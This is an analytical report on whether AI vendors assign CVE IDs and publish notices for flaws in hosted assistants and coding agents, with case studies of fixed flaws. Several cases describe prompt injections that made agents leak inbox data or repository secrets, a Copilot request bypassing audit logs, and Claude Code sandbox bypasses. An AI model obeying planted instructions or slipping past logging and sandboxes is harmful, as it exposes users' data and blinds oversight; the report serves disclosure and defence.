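Anthropic's scope as a CNA covers software, services and open-source projects that it develops, maintains or distributes, according to Callahan (2026) in *Anthropic's CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*. "Services" includes the hosted Claude assistant, so Anthropic can assign a CVE ID to a flaw there. OpenAI's scope also includes services. However, a scope only establishes which flaws a CNA is allowed to assign IDs to.

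Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) has no rules for assigning CVE IDs. In it, the company promised to acknowledge reports within three business days and to credit researchers in any public disclosure, "to the extent we choose to make" one. Anthropic therefore decides whether to publish, and the policy sets no threshold at which customers can expect a notice. Anthropic's bug bounty terms of May 2026 don't mention CVE IDs either.

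Anthropic states in those bounty terms that it fully supports researchers' right to publish. It also asks them not to tell anyone about a flaw until they have its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. A researcher who wants an ID from another CNA could have to wait for that confirmation. If Anthropic relied only on these terms, it would lose its right of first refusal under rule 3.2.4.2.

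CVE Records for Anthropic's installed software are already common. VulnCheck searched the full CVE list for the company's name and found 75 records. Forty credited Anthropic or affiliated researchers with finding the flaw, which mostly reflects how much the company investigates other people's software. The other 35 concerned tools such as Claude Code, a coding assistant that runs on the developer's machine, or third-party products that connect to Anthropic's. The search therefore provides little evidence of how often the company fixes flaws in its hosted services.

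### Why CISA wants AI companies in the program

On 14 April 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who heads vulnerability response at CISA, said AI companies "should be better represented" in the CVE program. CISA is the program's only federal sponsor. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as examples, although OpenAI was already a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA).

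The immediate concern was flaws that AI companies find in other people's software. Days earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in testing. Johannes Clos of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, described Anthropic as a potential CNA because it had identified vulnerabilities. Neither official asked the companies to publish more about ChatGPT or Claude.

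The volume of new records soon justified the concern. Epoch AI, a research group, found that June 2026 had more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity CVEs as any month before the Mythos announcement. By early August the CVE program had announced a pilot that lets selected AI companies assign IDs to vulnerabilities they find with their own models. Nextgov/FCW's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reported that Cerkovnik told a conference audience the program might need leaders with AI expertise and warned Congress against rules that would make such changes difficult.

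The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* sets an initial period of six months, followed by a review. A participating company works through several steps before it can publish a record:

1. It reproduces the flaw and has a person validate the finding. It also checks that nobody has already reported the same flaw.
2. It checks whether the product's supplier is a CNA. If so, the company must not assign an ID itself.
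3. If the product's security policy names another CNA, the company must work with that CNA unless restrictive terms make this impossible.
4. Otherwise, it tells the supplier about the flaw and explains that the supplier may get an ID from any CNA it chooses. If no CNA has assigned one after 72 hours, the company can assign an ID and publish.

The 72 hours are a minimum wait before assignment, and the company still has to follow a coordinated disclosure process and publish as few unpatched flaws as possible. It should also propose a fix where feasible and explain whether attackers could realistically reach the flaw in normal use.

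The pilot does little for hosted AI services. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all CNAs, so a participant that found a flaw in a competitor's assistant could not assign it a CVE identifier. The participant could not do so even if the competitor refused to, as OpenAI generally would, although the CVE program's ordinary rules are more permissive after such a refusal. Participants must also identify each product by its repository or download, and a purely hosted assistant may have neither.

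Any flaw that a participant discloses publicly should get an ID "regardless of severity level", provided it meets the program's criteria. None of these vendors has promised that much openness about its own hosted services. The difference is partly justified, because users of the software that the labs investigate usually have to install a fix, and even a minor flaw may affect when they do it.

### Deadlines for other people's software

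The AI companies also decide how long to wait before publishing a flaw they have found in someone else's product. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced much shorter deadlines for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed deadline. Google keeps the 90-day deadline that Anthropic is abandoning.

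| Situation | Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic, from 2027 | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical flaw | 90 days | 30 days | No fixed deadline | 90 days |
| Less serious flaw | 90 days | 45 days | No fixed deadline | 90 days |
| Attackers already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days | May publish; no set period | 7 days if previously unknown and unpatched |
| Maintainer doesn't respond | Aims to contact an outside coordinator after 30 days | After 15 days | May publish or tell others; no set period | 90-day deadline still applies |
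| Full technical details once a patch exists | After 45 days | After 30 days | No set period | May publish when the fix is released |

Anthropic's reason for the change is that two assumptions behind the old deadlines no longer hold. The first was that human developers would need a long time to repair a flaw, and the second was that the flaw would stay private because nobody else was likely to find it. AI models can now help write the repair, and Anthropic sees more cases of different people discovering the same flaw. If an attacker with a similar model is likely to find a flaw within weeks, keeping it private for three months mainly leaves users unaware of the danger.

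The counterargument is that maintainers may not be able to keep up. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, about 12% of those reported. The share of real flaws patched may be somewhat higher, since some findings may be false positives, and many of the unpatched findings may have been recent. Even so, a maintainer who couldn't fix a flaw in 90 days may not fix it in 30, and publishing an unpatched flaw gives attackers a description of it.

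To limit that risk, Anthropic supplies a patch or another mitigation where it can, and agrees on a manageable pace before sending one project many reports. Flaws in critical infrastructure, or in technical standards that many products share, can have longer deadlines. The new timelines don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed. Anthropic is giving maintainers another 30 days to deal with serious flaws already past the old 90-day limit.

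OpenAI gives maintainers more control by normally publishing only with their explicit consent. It may publish without consent if there is credible evidence of attacks, if the maintainer is unresponsive or unlikely to act, or if the law or the public interest requires it. This flexibility helps maintainers who need more time, but it also lets OpenAI depart from its own policy, and neither maintainers nor users can predict when it will publish.

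In October 2026 OpenAI proposed a more detailed process for handling critical flaws in widely used software, after a two-month response to vulnerabilities in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes five stages. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a repair, partly by using AI models to look for ways around the repair. They then give selected distributors and hosting companies time to prepare, bring in governments, inform a wider group, and publish guidance once the patch is out. OpenAI was still asking maintainers and researchers how long the disclosure period should be.

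These policies don't set deadlines for the companies' own hosted services. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* generally leaves outside reports about Anthropic's systems to the company's older disclosure policy, which has no fixed date for publication. Google writes that it "expects to be held to the same standard" as other vendors, so an outside researcher could reasonably give it 90 days. Anthropic's argument about rediscovery is a good reason for any provider to fix a hosted flaw quickly, but a weaker reason to publish afterwards, because anyone who rediscovers the flaw can no longer use it against that service.

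## What happened in documented cases?

In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that had left gaps in customers' security records, and decided not to tell those customers. The flaw was entirely in a hosted service. The case is unusually well documented for a silent fix because the researcher who reported the flaw published an account of his exchanges with Microsoft.

### Missing entries in Copilot's audit log

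Many companies that use Microsoft 365 rely on its audit log, a record of who opened which files and when. If an employee asks Copilot to summarise a file, the log should show that Copilot read it on the employee's behalf. On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed that some of these entries were missing. A user who worded a request in a certain way could get Copilot to read a file without leaving a record.

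*Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, Korman's account for Pistachio, gives the example of an employee who collects files before leaving to start a competitor. Korman came across the flaw while testing a product that depended on the log, so ordinary requests had probably also left gaps at companies where nobody was hiding anything.

Korman reported the flaw immediately. Microsoft began trying to reproduce it on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although the case was still officially at the reproduction stage. Korman worried that Microsoft would now say it couldn't reproduce the flaw. On 2 August, Microsoft told him that a full fix would follow on 17 August and that he could publish the day after that.

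Microsoft gave Korman two different reasons for not assigning a CVE ID. It first said that it assigned IDs only when customers had to act, a policy it had dropped in June 2024. When Korman sent a link to the newer policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated the flaw "important", one step below "critical", and that this was below the threshold for assigning IDs to flaws in hosted services. Nobody had mentioned a rating to him before. Korman accepted that the second reason was consistent with the policy.

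On 14 August Microsoft told him in a call that it had no plans to disclose the flaw. Heise online's German news report *AI assistant* contrasted this with the transparency Microsoft had promised in 2024, after attackers stole a master key to its Azure cloud.

Korman also objected to the threshold. The CVE rules recommend publishing a flaw of any severity if anyone other than the vendor needs to assess their risk, and he thought Microsoft should have considered what this flaw did instead of relying on its severity label. He has a good case, because a hospital covered by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, may depend on the log to show who looked at patients' records, and lawyers use such logs as evidence. A notice couldn't have restored the missing entries, but an investigator who had read one would know that before 18 August 2025 Copilot could have accessed a file without leaving a log entry.

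The investigator would also need to know when the problem began, but Microsoft gave no start date. According to Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion*, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same issue at the Black Hat conference in August 2024. If it was the same flaw, customers' logs were unreliable for at least a year, and anyone who saw the talk could have exploited it. However, a conference talk is not a private report to Microsoft, and it is unclear when the company's security team first connected the talk to the flaw. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists 4 July 2025 as the incident date in *Incident 1218*, but that is only the day Korman noticed the problem.

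### A repair that didn't last

Copilot Studio is a hosted Microsoft tool for building AI agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes four kinds of change to an agent that should have appeared in the customer's audit log but didn't. These included removing the login requirement and turning off conversation recording. Someone with editing rights could have opened an internal agent to anonymous outsiders and used it to extract company data, leaving no record of the change or the conversation.

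Datadog, which sells monitoring software, reported the flaw on 2 September 2025. Microsoft rated it "important" and restored the missing entries by 5 October. Datadog confirmed in mid-October that all four were appearing, but by 13 November two of them were missing again. Microsoft said in December that it was developing another fix, then told Datadog on 2 March 2026 that its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog was still seeing the problem when it published its findings on 10 March.

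Datadog's detailed timeline mentions neither a CVE ID nor a notice to customers. Under its policy, Microsoft had not promised either for a flaw with that rating.

The provider of a hosted service can accidentally undo a repair without anyone outside noticing, whereas an administrator who has installed a repaired program can reasonably assume that the repair is still there. Datadog discovered this lapse because it kept testing. According to its summary, the original gap lasted until at least 25 September and was fully repaired by 5 October, so a customer reviewing old logs couldn't be sure whether the gap was still open during the ten days in between.

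### Unnumbered flaws in ChatGPT and Gemini

ChatGPT's Deep Research agent writes reports by searching the web and any accounts the user has connected. In 2025 the security company Radware discovered that hidden instructions in an email could make the agent send private information from the user's inbox to an attacker. The user only had to ask the agent to research the inbox. Radware called the flaw ShadowLeak and reported it on 18 June through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes.

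According to Radware's timeline, reproduced in *ShadowLeak* (Paganini, 2025), OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August without telling Radware, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September. In The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the report, said the company was continually improving its safeguards against prompt injection, and welcomed researchers' help. The quoted remarks don't cover how long users had been exposed or whether OpenAI had searched its logs for attacks.

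The flaw could have affected anyone who had connected Gmail to Deep Research. Radware thought the same attack would work through other connected services, such as Google Drive and Dropbox. OpenAI introduced the agent in February, so the exposure lasted six months at most.

Radware saw no sign that attackers had used ShadowLeak, but it would have had difficulty detecting such attacks, and OpenAI was in a much better position to check. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) explains that the agent sent the data from OpenAI's own servers, so an affected company had no traces on its own network to examine.

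Radware's advisory lists no CVE ID for ShadowLeak. Microsoft had published one that June for EchoLeak, a similar leak from Copilot.

Tenable had reported a different ChatGPT flaw on 15 April 2025. A link to ChatGPT could contain a message that the site submitted as soon as the page loaded, so one click could give the assistant an attacker's instructions. According to the timeline in Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), OpenAI announced on 30 April that a fix had reached every user, but Tenable found on 6 May that the problem persisted. OpenAI asked Tenable for ideas. On 11 July, three days before Tenable planned to publish, OpenAI said it had added protections against automatic submission.

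Tenable rated this flaw high severity and listed no CVE ID. CoSnitch, which relied on much the same weakness in Microsoft's Copilot Personal, received a CVE ID in 2026. The difference fits the two vendors' policies on hosted flaws, although OpenAI didn't publish its policy until November 2025.

That same month, Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) described seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including the link flaw. An attacker could combine some of them to extract a user's stored memories and chat history. Tenable had reported all seven to OpenAI and worked with it to fix some, but several of Tenable's demonstrations still worked on GPT-5, then the latest model. The post describes the link flaw in the present tense, four months after OpenAI's second repair, so readers can't tell whether that repair held. A dated notice from OpenAI would have helped clarify this.

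Google's assistant had comparable problems. Tenable's *The Trifecta* covers three flaws in Gemini products, all since repaired:

- Gemini Cloud Assist, a helper for Google Cloud customers, could follow instructions that an attacker had planted in the logs it read.
- An attacker could inject searches that influenced the model Gemini uses to personalise results.
- Gemini's browsing tool could leak a user's location and saved information.

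Tenable (2025) released an advisory on 19 March for a flaw in Cloud Assist, which it rated medium. On 25 July it released another, with the same rating, for a flaw in Gemini itself (Tenable, 2025). Both advisories have a number from Tenable's own series but no CVE ID. Google's policies didn't guarantee an ID for either flaw unless someone requested one, and Tenable may not have asked.

Tenable's ID numbers serve some of the same purposes as a CVE ID, but they cover only the flaws Tenable chooses to publish. A customer who wanted a full list for Gemini or ChatGPT would have to search the websites of every company that looks for such flaws.

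### Coding agents that could leak a project's keys

In the remaining cases, users run part of the software themselves. GitHub, a Microsoft company, stores the code of software projects, and its Actions service runs tasks automatically when something happens in a project. Some projects use it to start an AI agent that reviews a proposed change or works on a reported problem. The agent may have access to the project's secret keys while it reads text that anyone can write.

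Aonan Guan, a security engineer at Wyze Labs, tested three of these agents with help from researchers at Johns Hopkins University. Text written by a stranger could make each agent publish secret keys where the stranger could read them. With Anthropic's and Google's agents, this could happen without any action by the project's members, while GitHub's agent first had to be assigned the task by a member.

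The number of projects at risk is unknown. By default, GitHub Actions doesn't give secrets to workflows triggered by pull requests from forks, but some projects override this (Guan, 2026, *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*).

All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid for them.

| | Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Google's Gemini CLI Action | GitHub's Copilot Agent |
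|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | $100, in November 2025 | $1,337 | $500, in March 2026 |
| What the vendor changed | Blocked one system command and added a warning to the documentation | Added protective instructions to the system prompt | Said it was exploring further restrictions |
| What it said about the flaw | The tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" | No explanation reported | A "previously identified architectural limitation" |

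Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of them had published an advisory or assigned a CVE ID by 15 April 2026, and that none answered questions from The Register, a technology news site. Guan had told Anthropic about the flaw in October 2025.

Anthropic's warning is a partial defence. In it, the company advised people to use the tool only on changes from contributors they trusted, and recommended a setting that makes the agent wait until a project member approves an outsider's contribution. New users could have learned all they needed from this, but existing users had little reason to reread the documentation. Anthropic had also raised its severity rating for the flaw from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, and a flaw that serious would normally justify notifying existing users.

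GitHub's justification is weaker. It first closed the report, saying that this was a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan then showed from the agent's code that GitHub had built a filter to keep these secrets away from the commands the agent ran, and GitHub reopened the case. GitHub evidently thought the attack mattered enough to build a filter against it, and its users would want to know that the filter had failed.

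None of the vendors had a complete fix. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan said that Google's agent had kept all its tools, and that the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with different wording, though he hadn't tried a full bypass. This may be why nobody wrote an advisory, since vendors usually use advisories to tell users which version to install. But the rules allow a CVE ID for a flaw with no fix, and the advice users needed was about settings and permissions anyway.

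Another explanation, given in The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, is that no established framework exists for disclosing flaws in AI agents. This explanation was weaker by April 2026 than it would have been a few years earlier. GitLab and Microsoft had both assigned CVE IDs to prompt injections that leaked data, and Anthropic's own Git MCP server, which connects AI models to code repositories, had three CVE IDs.

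### Two holes in Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code runs on the developer's machine. Its network sandbox is supposed to restrict which internet addresses it can reach, so that a prompt injection can't make it send the developer's passwords or source code to an attacker. The sandbox had at least two flaws when it became generally available on 20 October 2025.

Because of the first flaw, a sandbox that a user had set to block all outside connections allowed all of them. Anthropic fixed this in an update on 26 November, 37 days after the launch, and the flaw received the ID CVE-2025-66479. But the record, copied in GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), names only sandbox-runtime, a library inside Claude Code. Guan, who had also reported the flaw, asked for a separate ID for Claude Code. Anthropic declined, telling him, "The root cause is in the library."

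Anthropic was probably right to use a single CVE ID, since one repair to the library fixed the problem and flaws that can't be fixed independently should share an ID. But it could have listed Claude Code as an affected product in the library's CVE record, or told Claude Code users in a notice. Guan pointed out that most of them had never heard of the library, so searching for flaws in Claude Code wouldn't necessarily have led them to the record.

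The second flaw was in the filter that checks each address against the user's list of approved sites. The filter and the operating system could read the same address differently, so the filter could approve a connection that went somewhere else. The flaw exposed only people who had approved every address under a domain, such as google.com.

Guan reported this flaw on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic closed the report as a duplicate. Anthropic told SecurityWeek (*Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*) that its own staff had already found the flaw. They had added the fix to the library's public code on 27 March and released it in Claude Code 2.1.88 on 31 March. Counting to 31 March, the flaw was in the product for 162 days. Guan counted to version 2.1.90, which came slightly later.

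In *Even Claude agrees*, Lyons (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying that "anyone can view" the code change. Guan doesn't dispute the timeline but complains that Anthropic published no advisory or CVE ID and didn't mention the flaw in its release notes. He regards an ID as optional but an advisory as essential, because users with a broken sandbox, unlike those with none, believe there is a boundary.

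Anthropic's reply establishes who found the flaw first, which matters for the bounty and the credit but not for whether users should have been told. Publishing the code change did let outsiders check when Anthropic fixed the flaw, which they can't do with Copilot or ChatGPT. But the people most likely to study code changes are specialists, including attackers looking for flaws that others haven't patched yet, and they could have read the fix four days before ordinary users could install it.

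Anthropic does disclose some flaws in Claude Code. OSV (2026), a database of flaws in open-source software, has an entry for CVE-2026-25725, published in February 2026. Malicious code inside the sandbox could create a settings file that ran commands outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code started. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.2. This flaw and the faulty address filter both defeated the sandbox, but Anthropic has not explained why only one of them got an ID.

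Anthropic's practice may have changed since then. It became a CNA in July 2026, and it has hired Lindsey Cerkovnik, previously of CISA, as its head of vulnerability disclosure, according to SecurityWeek.

### Users who stay on an old version

OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak protected every Deep Research user, including those who never heard about the flaw, while Anthropic's fix for the address filter protected only people who installed version 2.1.88 or later. A developer who still runs an earlier version in December 2026 remains exposed more than eight months after the fix came out.

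Many teams deliberately "pin" each tool they use to a specific version, so that a faulty or malicious update can't reach them automatically, and upgrade when they see a reason to. Guan said he knew some users of the coding agents had pinned vulnerable versions. If the release notes don't mention a security fix, these teams have no reason to hurry, and without a CVE ID, a vulnerability scanner won't warn them either.

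When a provider doesn't disclose a flaw in a hosted service, the main effect is that customers have a harder time investigating whether attackers used it in the past. Users of installed software have the same difficulty, and attackers may also still be able to exploit the flaw.

An advisory also carries more risk for installed software, because attackers can use it against anyone who hasn't upgraded. That justifies preparing the fix first and leaving out some technical details, but it is a poor reason to stay silent once attackers can study the repaired code.

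Hosted services can also leave people on old versions if only a newer model has the fix. When Tenable published its seven ChatGPT findings, users could still choose GPT-4o, the model Tenable had used for most of its research.

### How far so few cases can take the argument

All these cases became public because someone outside the vendor found a flaw and wrote about it. They can't be used to estimate how often vendors fix flaws silently, because outsiders don't know how many flaws each company fixes. A flaw that a provider's staff find and fix on its own servers would almost never appear in a collection like this. The faulty address filter is a partial exception, but outsiders know about it only because Guan found it independently and the code was public.

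Researchers who got a CVE ID and a prompt public notice had less reason to write about the vendor's conduct, so the documented cases probably make vendors look worse than they are. Even in these cases, Datadog thanked Microsoft, and Radware (2025) commended OpenAI's collaboration although OpenAI hadn't told Radware when it fixed the flaw.

Most of the finders also sell security products, so they benefit if customers decide that a vendor's own protections aren't enough. This is a reason to be careful about their claims of scale, though there is little reason to doubt their dates, which the vendors could easily contradict. In its press release, Radware cited ChatGPT's 5 million paying business users to suggest how many people ShadowLeak might have exposed. Only those who had connected an inbox or another source of private data to Deep Research were at risk, and Radware didn't know how many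 had.

The evidence that a flaw has no CVE ID also varies in strength. Microsoft refused to give Korman one. For ShadowLeak and Tenable's findings, the researchers' advisories don't list an ID, so it is unclear whether anyone asked for one or whether a vendor assigned one later.

None of the accounts identifies a victim. However, the Copilot flaw removed the log entries an investigator would have used, and ShadowLeak left no trace on the customer's network, so in both cases the lack of known victims is weak evidence that there were none.

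In the Convercent dispute, Ermini argued that learning about a bug in a hosted application doesn't help its users in any way. The audit log case is a counterexample, because customers who knew about the flaw would have treated their own records differently. Estimating how common such cases are would require a sample that the complainants didn't choose, such as a random selection of closed bug bounty reports, which vendors would have to agree to release.

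## Is a public notice worth issuing when customers have nothing to patch?

People who think a vendor need not publish a repaired hosted flaw mostly rely on one argument. When Microsoft changed its own policy in 2024, it described the old view as a common understanding in the industry: customers with no update to install needed no more information to stay secure. Childs, Sparks and Ermini have each used parts of the argument. In full, it runs like this:

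1. A CVE ID exists to prompt somebody to act.
2. When a provider repairs its own service, its customers have nothing to do.
3. Every record costs effort, both for the vendor that writes it and for everyone who has to read it.
4. A published description may help attackers.
5. So a hosted flaw that the provider has already repaired doesn't need a CVE ID.

Publishing a notice has drawbacks, though they are smaller for hosted flaws than for installed software. The claim that customers have nothing to do is often false. The argument's conclusion also concerns only CVE IDs, so it can't justify complete silence. A vendor that accepted the whole argument could still publish an advisory without an ID or email its customers.

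### Does a CVE ID have to prompt action?

Many security teams use CVE IDs as a to-do list, which works well for software they run themselves. But an ID also gives a vulnerability a shared name, and the current rules recommend assigning one even when outsiders only need to assess their risk.

Some flaws that require action never get a CVE ID. In August 2026 CISA updated its guidance on BOD 26-04, the directive which sets how quickly US federal agencies must fix vulnerabilities. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure group disclose.io, CISA told agencies that CVE "is not a comprehensive list" and that they should fix the flaws it leaves out too.

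CISA also wrote that leaving some flaws out helps keep the CVE system usable, which supports people who want a shorter list. But its examples were mostly flaws in how a single organisation had set up its own website or login system, and few people outside that organisation could use a record of them. A flaw in Copilot or ChatGPT can affect thousands of organisations at once, and all of them could use a shared name for it.

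The directive also treats patching as only part of the response. Minimus' *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* explains that an agency must check whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it would give them partial or total control. In the worst cases, the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken in. Neither a patch nor a provider's repair to a hosted service removes an intruder or recovers stolen data.

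### What customers can do after the repair

On 21 May 2026 Microsoft published advisories for eight critical flaws in its cloud services, five of which had the maximum CVSS score of 10. It had already fixed them and told customers they did not need to do anything. Security Point Break's *Microsoft Quietly Patches 8 Critical Cloud Vulnerabilities* argues that customers still had work to do.

One of the flaws, CVE-2026-23652, was in Power Pages, a service that lets staff without programming skills build public websites connected to their company's internal data. An attacker could have typed crafted text into a public form and made Microsoft's servers run commands. A bank's lending team might have built a loan application site with Power Pages without telling the bank's security team. Security Point Break advised companies to find all such sites and restrict what anonymous visitors could reach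 through them. Doing so would limit the damage from the next flaw, though it wouldn't have helped with the one Microsoft had just fixed.

Nobody had reported attacks using any of the eight flaws. However, attackers had used an earlier flaw in Power Pages, CVE-2025-24989, before Microsoft repaired it. Even after the repair, a customer whose site had been entered would have needed to find out what the attackers took and whether they had left another way in.

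The table lists five things customers may need to do after a provider's repair, and where they could find the facts.

| Task | Facts the customer needs | In a CVE Record? | In a fuller public advisory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs for an attack | Start and end of the exposure window; the affected feature; what an attack looks like in the logs | The feature, usually; dates only sometimes; signs of an attack rarely | Yes, if the vendor has investigated |
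| Decide whether to report a breach | Whether anyone reached this customer's data, and which data | No | Only in general terms |
| Replace exposed passwords and keys | Which ones an attacker could have read, and when | Rarely | Yes |
| Correct incomplete records | Which entries may be missing or wrong, and for which dates | Only if the description is unusually full | Yes |
| Compare vendors | Each vendor's serious flaws, how long they lasted and who found them | Type and usually severity; duration only if it has both dates | Yes, but in a different format for each vendor |

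A public notice can help customers search their logs. Suppose a law firm kept client documents in ExampleCo's assistant, which exposed users' files from 1 September to 11 October 2026. If the firm knows both dates, it can search 40 days of logs, but if it knows only the date of the repair, it has to search everything since it began using the service. Some attacks on hosted services, such as ShadowLeak, leave no trace on the customer's own network, so the firm also needs to know which log to search.

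The notice also has to arrive while the logs still exist. Suppose the firm keeps its logs for 90 days and ExampleCo publishes on 20 December, 70 days after the repair, about as long as Google took with the Firebase Studio flaw. The firm's logs then go back only to 21 September, so it has lost the records for the first 20 days of the 40-day exposure window.

Whether the firm has to report the breach to its clients or a regulator may depend on whether a stranger opened its files. ExampleCo can't tell every customer that in a public document, so it would have to check its own logs and write to the firm. Because it kept those logs for only 30 days, it couldn't check the first ten days of the leak, but the firm could at least make its decision knowing about that gap.

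**Replacing passwords and keys.** If an attacker copied a key while the flaw was open, the key keeps working after the repair until the customer replaces it. The provider may be able to cancel keys it issued, but not passwords for other companies' systems that people pasted into a chat or uploaded in a file. People put many such secrets into AI assistants, so customers will often need to replace them.

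A public notice lets customers mark the affected period in their logs as unreliable, even though they can't restore entries the service never wrote. Microsoft's customers could have done this if they had known that entries were missing from Copilot's audit log.

A company choosing between two assistants might want to know how often each has exposed customers' data and for how long. CVE Records suit this best because they describe every vendor's flaws in one format. But the comparison works only if vendors follow similar rules for publishing, which they currently don't.

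For most of these tasks, a bare CVE Record is not enough. The ID helps people find the advisory and connect it with other reports, but the advisory has to contain the useful facts. The complaint that some records are "unactionable" is therefore fair for records like Microsoft's for Azure Monitor, which gave no dates or account of what an attacker could have reached. Adding those facts would answer the complaint without removing the record.

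Sometimes customers have nothing to do. If a flaw existed for 20 minutes and the provider has complete logs showing that nobody exploited it, there is no breach to report and no key to replace. Many customers also couldn't act on a detailed notice. A person who uses a free chatbot has no security team and no logs to search, though they can change a password or delete a sensitive file. The provider usually can't tell which customers need to act, because it doesn't know what they kept in the service or which records they rely on.

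### What attackers could learn

Attackers read security notices. Google's threat intelligence researchers counted 141 vulnerabilities disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026). They attributed the increase mainly to attackers turning high-risk flaws into working attacks faster. Attackers may be using AI to compare old and new versions of a program, along with patches and disclosure announcements, so they can attack people who haven't updated yet.

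That is a serious reason for care with installed software, but a hosted service that the provider has fully repaired has no old copies left to attack. Some risk remains in three situations:

- The repair is incomplete or doesn't last, as with Copilot Studio's audit log.
- Another company's product has the same weakness, as ChatGPT and Copilot Personal did.
- Some customers are still on an older model or haven't yet received a staged update.

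All three are reasons to test the repair, warn other providers and wait for the update to reach everyone before publishing, but they don't justify withholding the notice permanently. The vendor can also leave out the exact prompt or request that worked. Customers need to know what traces an attack leaves to search their logs, and a vendor can usually describe those without supplying a working attack.

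### The cost of a longer CVE list

The CVE list is already growing faster than people can deal with it. Abdullahi (2026) argues in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that security teams now need evidence of exploitation and business impact to decide what to patch. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck's count was 100,222 on 13 November and CVE.ICU's was 97,664 the next morning. CVE.ICU had counted 48,150 in all of 2025.

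Forecasters did not expect so many CVEs. The *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) predicted in May that the year would end with 65,632, already 50% more than the February forecast. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. According to VulnCheck, attackers still exploit about 1.4% of CVEs, so security teams have to find the dangerous flaws in a list twice as long.

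The strain is clearest at the National Vulnerability Database. NIST added scores and product data to nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). So in April 2026, NIST began choosing which records to complete, giving priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, among others. It moved unfinished records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, though users can email NIST to ask it to complete a particular record.

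Volume was only one cause of the backlog. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) found that it grew from about 13,000 vulnerabilities in June 2024 to over 27,000 by the end of 2025. The backlog began when a contract for analysts lapsed, and the inspector general blamed its growth on NIST's lack of planning. Even for flaws that attackers were already using, NIST took longer than one weekday to complete the data in 34% of the cases that the inspector general checked.

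It is unclear how many CVE records hosted AI services would add, because nobody outside the vendors knows how many flaws they fix. If 20 providers each published 50 a year, they would add 1,000 records, about 1% of the 2026 total. For comparison, VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total, even though Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in other people's software had received a lot of attention. The estimate of 1,000 could easily be too low, because providers can use the same AI tools to search their own services.

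These records should also take less work at NIST than most. The inspector general estimated that scoring severity and listing affected products took 80% of the time analysts spent on each record. A vendor reporting a flaw in its own service can supply the score, and customers have no installed copy to match against a product list. NIST is developing an AI agent to help complete records, according to its *ITL AI Webinar* (2026). If the agent works, each record will take even less work, although someone will still have to check its output for mistakes.

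### Daniel Stenberg's argument about costs

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a data transfer tool built into many products. In *a CVE dispute* (2026), he estimates that about 30 billion copies of its library, libcurl, are installed worldwide. Each new CVE for libcurl creates work for security teams everywhere, followed by patches and software updates. The curl project doesn't pay for that work, but Stenberg thinks the project has a responsibility to avoid causing it for theoretical problems.

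The project is a CNA and has published 57 CVEs since becoming one. It has an informal category, "lower than LOW", for flaws so unlikely to matter that it thinks a CVE ID would do more harm than good. One such flaw involved web addresses that begin with a dot. To exploit it, an attacker needed a person or program to use such an address, a way to make the address work at all, and an impostor server with a particular type of security certificate. The project fixed the flaw in December 2025 and declined to assign an ID.

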